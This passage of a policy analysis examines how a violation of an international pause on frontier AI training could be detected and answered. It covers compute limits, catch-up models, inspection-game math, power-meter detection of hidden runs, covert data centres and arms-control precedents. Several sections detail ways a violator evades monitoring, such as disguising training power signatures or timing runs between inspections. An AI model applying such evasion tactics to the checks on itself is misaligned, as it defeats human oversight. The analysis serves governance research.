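| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot (China) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145 |

The score is from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A limit of 10^26 operations would have forbidden Grok 4 but allowed GPT-5, which scored higher with less than a seventh of the compute. It would also have allowed Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored within about two points of Grok 4 and could have been trained on 10,000 H100s in 12 days. Epoch labels the figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but they would have to be badly wrong for compute to predict capability closely.

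Frontier training runs have also lengthened by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. Epoch AI expects this to stop at about nine months, a limit the trend would reach around 2027. A developer planning a longer run would do better to wait, because a run started later with better chips and methods would finish first. The 292-day run on 10,000 chips is already slightly over the limit.

### Better algorithms shrink the significant quantity

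The amount of uranium in a bomb barely changes from year to year, but the compute needed for a given level of AI capability keeps falling. Suppose that better algorithms and data cut it by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 3.3 × 10^25 in a year's time and 1.1 × 10^25 a year later. A limit that stayed at 10^26 would permit steadily more capable models, and a secret run aiming at a fixed capability would get shorter:

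| When the run starts | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 292 days | 29 days |
| In one year, with a threefold yearly gain | 97 days | 10 days |
| In two years, with a threefold yearly gain | 32 days | 3 days |
| In one year, with a tenfold gain | 29 days | 3 days |
| In one year, with a sixtyfold gain | 5 days | Half a day |

A violator might therefore gain by waiting. With only 5,000 chips, a run that starts today takes 585 days. If the violator waits a year and the threefold gain arrives, the run takes 195 days and finishes about 25 days sooner than if it had started today. Inspectors would have 195 days to find the run instead of 585.

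The threefold figure is the traditional one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, collects three estimates close to it: a halving of the required compute every eight months, a guess by Dario Amodei of about fourfold a year, and a study of open models that found about threefold. More recent estimates are often higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its sixtyfold estimate on how quickly the cheapest model at each level of capability has become cheaper, but the result depends on subjective weights given to the different levels.

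The sixtyfold figure applies to reaching a level that somebody has already reached. A follower is doing this until it catches up with a paused leader, so the faster estimates may apply to it. A violator already at the frontier has nobody ahead of it to show which methods work.

Epoch AI's newsletter also gives reasons to doubt that a small hidden project would get all of these gains. Some improvements work better at larger scale. In one set of experiments, the modern transformer design needed 6.3 times less compute than an older one at 10^15 operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern continues to frontier scale, part of the measured progress is available only to those who train very large models, and those training runs are the hardest to hide. But the experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations, roughly a hundred-millionth of the compute used in the runs an agreement would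 cover.

Much of the rest of the progress seems to come from better training data, including data that stronger models produce. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of a larger model's capabilities with about 3 per cent of that model's training compute. A small hidden project could use this method if it had access to a stronger model.

### What the run time leaves out

The formula covers one long run, usually pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. Before that run, developers do many smaller experiments to decide what to build. Anthropic points out that finding better algorithms also takes a great deal of compute. A could be months longer than the run if Birch has to do its experiments in secret too, but the experiments add nothing to A if Birch did them legally before signing. A cautious estimate of A would assume that Birch has its design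 ready, just as the IAEA's conversion times assume a well-prepared country.

After pretraining, developers train the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards the attempts that succeed. This has become a large part of making a frontier model, but Epoch AI found too little public data to say how fast the compute used for it is growing. Reinforcement learning lengthens A for a violator that starts from nothing, but it can also remove the need for a forbidden pretraining run. Birch could take a model it trained within the limit and spend all its hidden chips on reinforcement learning, which would not count as a violation if the agreement covered only pretraining.

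A finished model also performs better if its owner lets it work on a problem for longer or runs many copies at once. The same chips can be more valuable after the training run than during it, because they can then run many AI researchers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Better use of the chips would shorten the two and a half months that Birch needed after its run to turn the model into a lead.

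A violator can also skip much of the work by building on others' results. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can run and modify the models. Since January 2026, the best of these open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. The gap in hacking ability was six to seven months in October.

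Theft could be even faster. According to *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, American companies are far from secure against foreign governments. A government that stole a frozen model's weights would catch up in the time it takes to copy a file, and any improvement it then made would put it ahead.

### How far ahead the leaders are

The lead at the start of an agreement affects how long a violator needs. Among companies, that lead is small. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. The frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so a two-point lead equals about seven weeks of progress. The uncertainty in a single score is usually larger than two points, and Claude Fable 5.1 was three points ahead on software engineering. Some competitors are further back. Epoch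 AI's data show that when xAI released Grok 4.6 in August, it had roughly the score that OpenAI had reached in February.

The gap between the United States and China is wider. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. The strongest Chinese model in Epoch's data to mid-August 2026 is Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out on 16 July and scored 157.3.

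The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Kimi K3's lag behind the leading models depends on how one measures it. The leader's score jumps with each release, so a follower's score usually falls between two of the leader's. GPT-5.3 Codex, released in early February, scored slightly lower than Kimi K3, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released in early March, scored slightly higher, so the lag is either 5.3 or 4.4 months, depending on which model one counts from. A smooth line through the leading models' scores gives 5.2 months. The uncertainty in Kimi K3's own score matters more than the choice of method, because it puts the lag on that line anywhere from about three to seven months.

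Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7 per cent from Stanford's AI Index. A gap that small can still correspond to a lag of several months. In Epoch's data at the time, Kimi K3 scored about 3 per cent below the best American model but was about five months behind. For estimating A, the lag in months is more useful than the percentage gap.

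All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, so they understate the lead of a company that keeps its best model to itself. A party to an agreement would have to guess by how much.

### Why a six-month lead can take a year to close

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It reasons that much of China's progress comes from using algorithms that Americans discovered and from distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), so China would have little left to copy once it had nearly caught up.

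Gan expresses this idea as a formula. Let G be the gap between the two sides and let a be the progress the follower makes each month through its own research. Diffusion, meaning everything the follower picks up from the leader, closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month. Once the leader has halted, the gap shrinks at the rate a + δG:

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

If the gap was G₀ when the leader halted, then after t months it is

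G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

T = ln(1 + δG₀/a) / δ

As a numerical example, suppose one unit of progress is the amount the leader made each month before it halted, so a six-month lead is a gap of six units. A follower keeping pace also made one unit a month. If 0.2 of that came from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion, δ is about 0.13 and the formula gives 12 months.

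| Months since the leader halted | Remaining gap | Follower's progress per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 |

The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months. It needs another six months to close the rest, and during that time it has to rely mostly on its own research.

The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption, though. Gan took it and the six-month lead from the AI Futures Project's estimates, then worked out what share of the follower's progress would have to come from diffusion. Nobody has measured that share directly. If the catch-up time were still a year, the share would have to be 94 per cent with a four-month lead and 58 per cent with an eight-month lead. Gan calls the inputs illustrative, and the calculation mainly shows how much diffusion a one-year catch-up time would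 require.

The true figure could be shorter. In the formula, diffusion fades smoothly as the gap closes, but a follower that stole the leader's weights would close the whole gap at once, and one that relied on its own research would not slow down near the end. In Gan's fuller model, computing capacity keeps growing and the leader starts six months ahead. A follower that was keeping pace without copying anything catches up in 6 months, and one with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months.

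When a follower cheats and the lowest bar is the right one, the catch-up time is A. If the other side needs three months to respond, as Alder did, a catch-up time of 12 months leaves nine months to discover the violation, while a catch-up time of 4.4 months leaves about six weeks. These figures apply to a violation that begins on the first day of a pause. The time available shrinks as both sides accumulate chips.

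## How long a secret violation stays undiscovered

Whether nine months or six weeks is long enough to discover a violation depends on the chance of discovering it within one month, within two months, and so on.

### Detection as a monthly rate

The simplest model, which Gan uses, assumes that an undiscovered violation is equally likely to come to light in any month. If the detection rate is m per month, a violation stays secret for t months with probability e^(−mt), so the chance of discovery by month t is

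P(D ≤ t) = 1 − e^(−mt)

and the mean lag is 1/m. At a rate of 0.1 per month the mean lag is ten months, but 5 per cent of violations stay secret for more than 30.

A mean detection lag equal to the response window is too long. If Alder has nine months to discover Birch's run, a mean lag of nine months gives it only a 63 per cent chance of doing so in time.

| Required chance of discovery within nine months | Detection rate per month | Mean lag |
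|---|---|---|
| 63% | 0.11 | 9 months |
| 80% | 0.18 | 5.6 months |
| 95% | 0.33 | 3 months |

For 95 per cent confidence, the mean detection lag has to be about a third of the window, or about two weeks if the window is six weeks.

Several detection channels together expose a violation sooner than one alone. A violation stays secret only if every channel misses it, so if the channels are independent, their probabilities of missing it multiply and their detection rates add. Suppose whistleblowers alone would take 12 months on average to expose a hidden run, and intelligence agencies alone would take 18. Their monthly rates are 1/12 and 1/18, which add to 0.139, so together they would take 7.2 months on average.

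This is probably optimistic, as Milburn and Watman's 6 per cent is, because a project that keeps its staff quiet is likely to be careful about satellites and telephones too. The rate is also uncertain. Suppose Alder thinks it equally likely that Birch has hidden its run badly, with a mean lag of three months, or well, with a mean lag of 30. The chance of discovery within nine months is then 60 per cent, not the 81 per cent that averaging the two rates would give. By then nearly all the badly hidden runs would have been discovered. If a run exists and is still secret after nine months, there is a 94 per cent chance that it is well hidden, and waiting a few more months will not help much.

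### Inspections at regular intervals

Inspectors who visit every few months produce a different pattern. Suppose they come every k months and each visit has a probability q of exposing a violation. One that starts at a random time waits k/2 months on average for the first visit. It takes 1/q visits on average to expose it, so 1/q − 1 of them fail, and each failure adds k months:

mean lag = k/2 + k(1/q − 1) = k(1/q − 1/2)

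With quarterly visits that each have a 50% chance of detecting a violation, the mean lag is 3 × (2 − 1/2) = 4.5 months. Doubling the number of visits would cut it to 2.25 months, and making every visit succeed would cut it to 1.5. Improving the visits therefore helps more than doubling them here, especially since a trick that deceived the inspectors once may well deceive them again.

A violator that knows the timetable can start the day after the inspectors leave instead of at a random time, which raises the mean lag to k/q, or six months.

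### When the violator chooses the moment

Game theorists have studied this problem since the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned some of the first work on it. In an inspection game, an inspector with a limited number of visits faces an operator who decides whether and when to cheat. *Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005) analyses a version in which both sides can revise their plans after each visit and the inspector sometimes raises a false alarm.

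Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, solve a simpler version for any number of visits. A year of length T begins and ends with a thorough inspection that always exposes a violation. In between come n lighter inspections, each with a probability q of success, and the operator can see them happen. If both sides play as well as possible, the expected lag is

T / (1 + nq)

With three interim inspections that succeed half the time, this is 12/2.5, or 4.8 months. The inspector achieves it by visiting after 2.4, 4.8 and 7.2 months, which is earlier than even spacing would suggest. The expected lag for each possible start shows why:

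| Violation starts | Visits at months 3, 6 and 9 | Visits at months 2.4, 4.8 and 7.2 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the year | 5.6 months | 4.8 months |
| Just after the first visit | 5.3 months | 4.8 months |
| Just after the second visit | 4.5 months | 4.8 months |
| Just after the third visit | 3.0 months | 4.8 months |

Evenly spaced inspections reward an operator who cheats early. Scheduling the visits earlier removes that reward, so the inspector loses nothing by announcing the dates in advance.

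This schedule minimises the average lag, but the timely-detection test is whether discovery comes before a deadline. Avenhaus and Krieger treat these as separate problems, "playing for time" and "critical time", and a schedule that is better for one can be worse for the other. If the deadline is nine months, even spacing leaves the operator at most a 12.5 per cent chance of escaping discovery in time. Under the lag-minimising schedule, an operator who starts just after the first visit faces only two more visits in the next nine months, and so has a 25 per cent chance.

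Violations are also discovered sooner, on average, if the operator cannot tell when an inspection is taking place. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, finds that with a single interim inspection that never fails, the expected delay is six months if the operator sees the inspection happen and 12/e, or about 4.4 months, if not. Inspectors could get this benefit by checking sensor readings from another country, but not by sending a team to the site.

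### Monitoring declared sites

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six kinds of monitoring that could each provide separate evidence of a violation. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The other three rely on hardware: records kept by the chips themselves, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. They think governments could use the first three with fairly little preparation, but that a determined state could probably get around the hardware until much more research is done. Scher and Thiergart (2024) similarly think that inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips at once, but that most of the methods they examined need years of development.

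Chip records could expose a violation very quickly. Each chip would log traces of its work, and software would compare the logs with what the owner had declared. If someone read the logs every month and the check never failed, the mean lag would be two weeks, according to the formula for regular inspections. But the suspected violator owns the chips and can tamper with them in private.

A power meter outside the building avoids that problem. In most large training runs, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote a program that looks for this rhythm at a site whose owner claims to be running only finished models. When the owner did not disguise the training, the program detected at least 96 per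 cent of runs from five minutes of readings. They also tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm. The most effective one often prevented detection from five minutes of readings, but over a whole day the program still detected at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs.

In small-scale tests, disguised training also took 93 to 267 per cent more compute to produce an equally good model. If that held for large runs, disguising the 292-day run from the previous section would extend it to between 19 and 35 months, so the meter would lengthen A even if it failed to shorten D.

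These results come from simulated power readings, so nobody yet knows how the program would perform at a real site. The program wrongly flags an innocent site in 0.1 per cent of day-long checks, which would mean about one false alarm a day across 1,000 sites. Other machinery with a similar rhythm could also set it off.

If a company broke a pause by using an existing model for forbidden research, a meter would not detect it, because the chips would be doing what they normally do, but somebody in the building might notice. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests placing full-time auditors in high-risk organisations, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic are a voluntary step towards this. An auditor who sees the work every day might notice a breach within days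 or weeks, but there is no record yet to base an estimate on.

### Finding hidden sites

None of these devices helps if Birch's chips are in a building that Alder doesn't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider this the part of verification most likely to fail as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. They conclude that outsiders could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if the owners made no effort to hide them. A site with 10,000 draws about 10 megawatts and has unusually large cooling equipment for its size. An image classifier they cite recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all those below. They think a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice if its owner actively hid it, although 100,000 would be difficult to hide.

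At the upper end of that range, a hidden cluster could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate what outsiders could find but not how soon they could find it, and the timely-detection test requires both estimates.

Of about 20.2 million AI chips in the world, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. If an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory onwards, inspectors would need to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement began. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, partly because a violator could spread a run across many small sites.

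People may be the best source of information about a hidden site. If 300 people know about Birch's run and each has a one in 1,000 chance of reporting it in a given month, the detection rate is 0.3 per month and the mean lag is 3.3 months. If only 30 people know, the mean lag is 33 months. Governments can make each person more likely to report. Scher suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But fewer people may know about a run as AI systems take over more of the research, and this could lengthen the lag by more than any reward shortens it.

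The lag matters most during the run, because stopping the run then prevents the model from being finished. The table compares the channels for the two run times used earlier. All the performance figures except the power meter's 87 per cent are assumptions, as is the violation's random start time.

| Channel | Performance | Discovery before a 29-day run ends | Discovery before a 292-day run ends |
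|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter at a declared site | Finds 87% of disguised runs within a day | At least 87% | At least 87% |
| Chip records at a declared site | Read monthly, never fail | 95% | 100% |
| Quarterly inspection of a declared site | Each visit succeeds half the time | 16% | 89% |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Mean lag of 7.2 months | 12% | 74% |

Only detection channels that are not yet in use give good warning of a short run. Existing channels could detect a long run if inspectors know where to go or someone discloses it. A violator who knew the inspection dates could fit a 29-day run between two visits, and inspectors would then discover it only if it had left records.

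Small experiments are even harder to find. Scher cites an estimate that about half the algorithmic innovations in two well-known models took fewer than eight H100s each to develop, and knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But researchers need more chips to check whether an idea works at scale, which gives the other side a later chance to detect the work.

### How long past violations took to find

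The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, took effect in March 1975. The Soviet Union had helped bring it about but kept running a very large secret programme. An anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 made American officials suspicious, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments got detailed evidence only in October 1989, more than 14 years after the treaty took effect, when Vladimir Pasechnik, director of one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain.

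Iran began building its enrichment plant at Natanz in about 2001. An exiled opposition group revealed the site in August 2002, so it stayed undiscovered for between one and two years, or less if intelligence agencies already knew about it. Iran maintained that it was not yet obliged to declare the plant. Syria began building a reactor in its eastern desert at around the same time. Israel obtained photographs of the inside in early 2007, about six years after construction began, and bombed the building that September.

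These three lags average about seven years. If discoveries came at a constant rate, the chance of discovering a violation within nine months would be only 10 per cent. Three cases are too few to establish a rate, but the discoveries were made by a defector, an opposition group and a spy agency, and none by routine inspection.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Mauricio Baker, 2023), a review of nuclear verification as a whole, finds the same pattern. No country is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under the IAEA's standard safeguards. Yet Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret facilities while under those safeguards, without the agency noticing. The safeguards were meant for declared sites, and the agency still depends on national intelligence services for tips about undeclared ones.

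After Iraq came close to building a bomb, governments gave the agency wider powers through agreements called Additional Protocols. Baker knows of no major failure under these, but they have barely been tested, since Iran is the only country known to have pursued a weapons programme while one was in force. Settling doubts under them can also take a long time. For 2021, the agency reported that it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 countries with full agreements had undeclared nuclear activities.

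Baker's review is still fairly encouraging about nuclear weapons, because every programme that inspectors missed ended or was discovered before it produced a weapon. A six-year detection delay can be short enough if a bomb takes longer to build, but it would be far too long for an AI violation that gives the violator an advantage within a year.

The known cases also make discovery look faster than it is, because violations that are still secret are missing from the average. Suppose the true mean lag is ten years and a group of programmes all began ten years ago. About 63 per cent will have come to light, after an average of 4.2 years. A historian who knew only about those would estimate a mean lag less than half the true one.

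Baker doubts that many secret nuclear programmes are missing from the record, because a country that builds a bomb for deterrence or prestige wants others to know, and because new governments sometimes reveal what their predecessors did. The first reason is weaker for AI, since Birch could use a forbidden model to speed up its research for years in secret, and would lose much of the benefit if it revealed this.

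### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Most ways of shortening D give outsiders more access. More access helps reassure one side but exposes more of the other's secrets, a conflict Daley took from the political scientists Coe and Vaynman. An agreement needs enough access to reassure the first side but no more than the second will tolerate, and sometimes no level of access meets both conditions.

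AI agreements may be especially prone to this problem. An inspector who checks what a data centre is training could also learn how its owner trains permitted models, or where the building is vulnerable to sabotage. If the inspector stole the weights of a frozen frontier model, the extra access could shorten A by more than it shortened D. Gan's model omits this danger because it includes only the resources spent on monitoring.

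Countries have accepted similar risks before. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and that the IAEA reported no substantiated leak of the confidential information it had collected since 1970. Inspectors worked under escort, and hosts could cover warheads before the count. But inspectors can count warheads without learning how they work, whereas checking a training run means examining the code and data the owner most wants to protect.

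Supporters of privacy-preserving verification reply that the inspector needs only the result of the check. In one scheme that Baker and colleagues describe, a developer declares what its chips have been doing, and a separate computing cluster secured by both sides repeats part of the work. The cluster reports whether the results match without revealing the code or data. Power meters then show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing the site could have done. If it does, the site had no spare capacity for a secret run. Scher suggests something similar for research, with an AI system reading a company's code and reporting only possible violations.

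If these methods worked, they would remove much of Coe and Vaynman's difficulty at declared sites. However, Baker and colleagues listed the shared clusters as still to be built, and Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". They suggest using more physical access to make up for the missing technology until it exists, but Coe and Vaynman expect governments to resist such access. Power meters are a partial exception because they reveal little about the model.

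Violations at undeclared sites are harder to discover, because even careful checks at declared data centres don't show what is happening elsewhere. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the inspected member has no right to refuse. According to Scher, no country has ever demanded such an inspection.

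## Whether a response can still undo the advantage

In January 1961 Fred Iklé, then at the RAND Corporation, published "After Detection – What?" in *Foreign Affairs*. Negotiators of a nuclear test ban were arguing mainly about how to detect secret tests, and Iklé pointed out that detection alone does not hurt the violator. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes his warning that even a high chance of discovery will not deter a nation that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

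*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) lists the possible reactions to a violation: the anger of world opinion, political measures by the injured country, military measures that restore the balance, and measures that go beyond restoring it. Iklé expected little of world opinion, because people forget quickly. He thought sanctions would worry a cautious government more than an adventurous one, and that the injured country might drop them to protect a policy it cared about more.

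Iklé also thought that restoring the balance would be a weak deterrent. A violator that is caught ends up level with its rival, and one that isn't caught comes out ahead, which he described as "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter cheating, the injured country must be willing to leave the violator worse off, even if that means higher military spending and a more intense arms race. The timely-detection test is less demanding, because it requires only that the response restore the balance before the advantage becomes permanent.

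### The four parts of the response delay

Suppose Alder's three-month response delay, L, consisted of one month each for confirming the evidence, deciding what to do and doing it. The action worked immediately, since chips stop computing when switched off. Now suppose Birch disputes the engineer's documents and Alder needs four more months to confirm them.

| | Original case | Slower confirmation |
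|---|---|---|
| Confirming the evidence | 1 month | 5 months |
| Deciding | 1 month | 1 month |
| Acting | 1 month | 1 month |
| Waiting for the action to work | None | None |
| Response delay (L) | 3 months | 7 months |
| Response window (w), if A is 12 months | 9 months | 5 months |

Alder discovered Birch's run after seven months, which was soon enough in the original case but is two months too late here. Monitoring with a mean lag of three months would have given Alder a 95 per cent chance of discovering a run within the nine-month window, but gives it an 81 per cent chance within a five-month window. To restore the 95 per cent chance, Alder would have to cut the mean lag to 1.7 months.

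Confirmation can be slow because others have to believe the evidence. Roberts recalls that the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and South-East Asia, but failed to convince many of its allies, who concluded that they could not trust American evidence. He adds that allies may find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to join in penalties. An AI violation could raise the same difficulty, especially if the proof came from a spy whom the accusing government could not expose.

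Governments can save time on the decision by agreeing on the consequences beforehand, as Daley proposes, but they still have to be willing to impose them.

### Slow responses to known violations

The United States first raised the Krasnoyarsk radar with the Soviet Union in 1983, according to *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019). Moscow replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the ABM Treaty allowed. Three members of Congress who visited in 1987 doubted that it would be much use for that. Washington insisted on complete dismantlement, and American officials reportedly warned that the Senate might not approve START while the dispute continued. Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in September 1989 to dismantle the radar. The response had taken six years, compared with the roughly 18 months American intelligence took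 to notice the radar.

The dispute over Russia's 9M729 cruise missile lasted just as long and ended worse. The United States raised its concerns privately in 2013 and in 2014 publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty. The treaty's dispute commission did not meet about the missile until late 2016. The United States waited until late 2017 to name the missile and until November 2018 to describe the violation in public. It showed its evidence to some NATO allies but never to Russia. The treaty ended in August 2019, six months after the United States gave notice. Withdrawal left the United States free to build similar missiles, but it did not remove the Russian ones.

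Sometimes a government prefers not to respond. In 2007 Russia tested a single-warhead missile, the Topol-M, with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. Podvig and Woolf say that this would normally have violated START, and that it let Russia deploy hundreds of additional warheads. The United States chose not to object. Since START required inspectors to be able to tell a new type from an old one, the two sides agreed that Russia would attach a red box to the RS-24's container.

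The Allies were even more passive towards Germany after the First World War. The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men, and in December 1924 Allied inspectors reported that Germany was breaking several provisions. According to the American think tank NIPP (2021), Britain and France withdrew from the northern Rhineland anyway in January 1926, and the inspectors left a year later. When German troops marched back into the Rhineland in March 1936, the Allies protested but did not act, partly because they greatly overestimated the German army. NIPP says historians agree that military action would have succeeded quickly. The Allies therefore still had time to respond more than 11 years after the inspectors' report, but they thought it was too late.

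Podvig and Woolf explain that American and Russian negotiators normally design treaties to survive a significant violation and leave time for an adequate response. An AI agreement may not leave that much time. In Gan's example, a cheating follower needed about 34 months to gain a nine-month lead, so a six-year response would come far too late even if the leader discovered the cheating on the first day.

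### Restarting, cutting off chips and inspecting more closely

Alder could respond by restarting its own programme, if it still wanted to race. It would not need a government's help, so it might act within weeks of confirming the violation. But it would have to bring back any staff and chips it had moved to other work, then do the training Birch had already done. If Alder started at the beginning of November with 100,000 chips, it would match Birch's run in mid-August, more than seven months after Birch's lead had become permanent. With 500,000 chips, it would finish at the end of December, just as the lead was becoming permanent.

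Restarting also recovers less of the lost ground in AI than in a missile race. If one side secretly builds a hundred missiles, the other can draw level by building a hundred of its own. But if Birch is ten months ahead in research and both companies then work at the same speed, Birch stays ten months ahead. Alder catches up only if it works faster or can copy Birch's work. In Gan's example, the responder was much faster, so it passed the cheating follower within two months of restarting.

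Cutting off the supply of new chips takes even longer to have an effect. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a powerful state could keep the most advanced chips from reaching a rival for months or even years, because their supply is easy to disrupt. But the violator would keep the chips it already had. Suppose two countries start with equal computing capacity, and the violator's stops growing while the other's keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the recent rate. After three months the violator would still have nearly four-fifths of the other country's capacity, and after a year less than two-fifths. A blockade could therefore do a lot of damage to a programme that needs years, but very little to a training run that has already begun.

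A cloud company can close a customer's account almost at once, but this helps only if the violator rents its chips from a company that the responding government controls. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a way to reach chips elsewhere. Each AI chip would have a security processor in a tamper-resistant case, and the processor could require a signed operating licence. If the licences lasted a month, the government that issued them could stop a hidden cluster within a month by refusing to renew them, without finding the building. For this to work, states would first have to accept chips that somebody else could switch off.

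Other economic sanctions work by changing the violator's decisions, so nobody can predict how long they will take. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea in the 1990s, credited sanctions with an important part in getting its leaders to make the nuclear concessions Washington wanted. North Korea nevertheless tested a bomb in 2006. Sanctions may persuade a government to stop a training run, but they don't reduce the lead it has already gained.

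Stricter inspections also leave the lead in place, but they can shorten D for the next violation. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a party caught cheating could temporarily accept more intrusive inspections to rebuild trust, since discovering one secret data centre would make others wonder whether there were more. If each visit has a 50 per cent chance of detecting a violation, replacing quarterly visits with monthly ones would cut the mean detection lag from 4.5 months to 1.5. This reduction applies only to sites the inspectors know about.

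### Sabotaging a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a system of deterrence on a more drastic response. They expect that a great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival be the only one with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state could begin with covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. If both sides expected this, neither would try to win the race outright. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

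A country with nuclear submarines can retaliate after an attack, but sabotage has to happen before the rival's project succeeds. The saboteur therefore needs to see what its rival is doing in time, and the proposal's critics and supporters disagree about whether it could. Hendrycks has suggested that the trigger for sabotage could be thousands of AIs doing AI research without human help. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that such research might produce a decisive advantage too quickly for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, this would take months to years. Even if they are right, a few months would barely be enough for a government that responded as quickly as Alder did.

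Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that counting chips and data centres could mislead a government. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and attack a harmless project, or it might miss a better algorithm, much as DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. That is a fair defence of the proposal, but it does not help a government decide whether to attack on uncertain evidence. Sabotage may be quick, but a cautious government would want more proof before bombing a data centre than before restarting its own research, so L might not be shorter.

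It is also unclear how much sabotage would achieve. MIRI points out that developers can return to the last good version of a model if someone corrupts its training. It also estimates that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. If an attack at the start of August had destroyed 11 per cent of Birch's chips, it would have delayed the end of the run by about ten days. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that a country can rebuild a data centre or move the training elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja think that sabotage would be useful even if it only slowed a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend resources on protecting its project. But an extra ten days would not have made much difference to Alder.

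A more destructive attack carries a greater risk of war. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might decide that attacking an American project was too dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattack, deterrence would rest only on the threat of missile strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja want states not to protect their projects so heavily, and expect sabotage to become more accepted as governments recognise the danger of superintelligence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that stability requires each side to have enough visibility and capacity for sabotage, and that states could deliberately increase both.

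MIRI would instead set the trigger much earlier, when someone makes advanced chips or gathers enough of them for frontier training. This seems the more promising change because it lengthens A. A state that acts when its rival starts to fill a huge data centre has months before the first run ends. But such a rule would also delay useful AI.

### When the model already exists

Birch finished its model two weeks before its chips were switched off. A finished model is a file, and one made of a trillion one-byte numbers would fit on a portable drive. Inspectors can confirm that a missile has been destroyed by watching workers cut it up, but they cannot prove that Birch has deleted every copy of its model.

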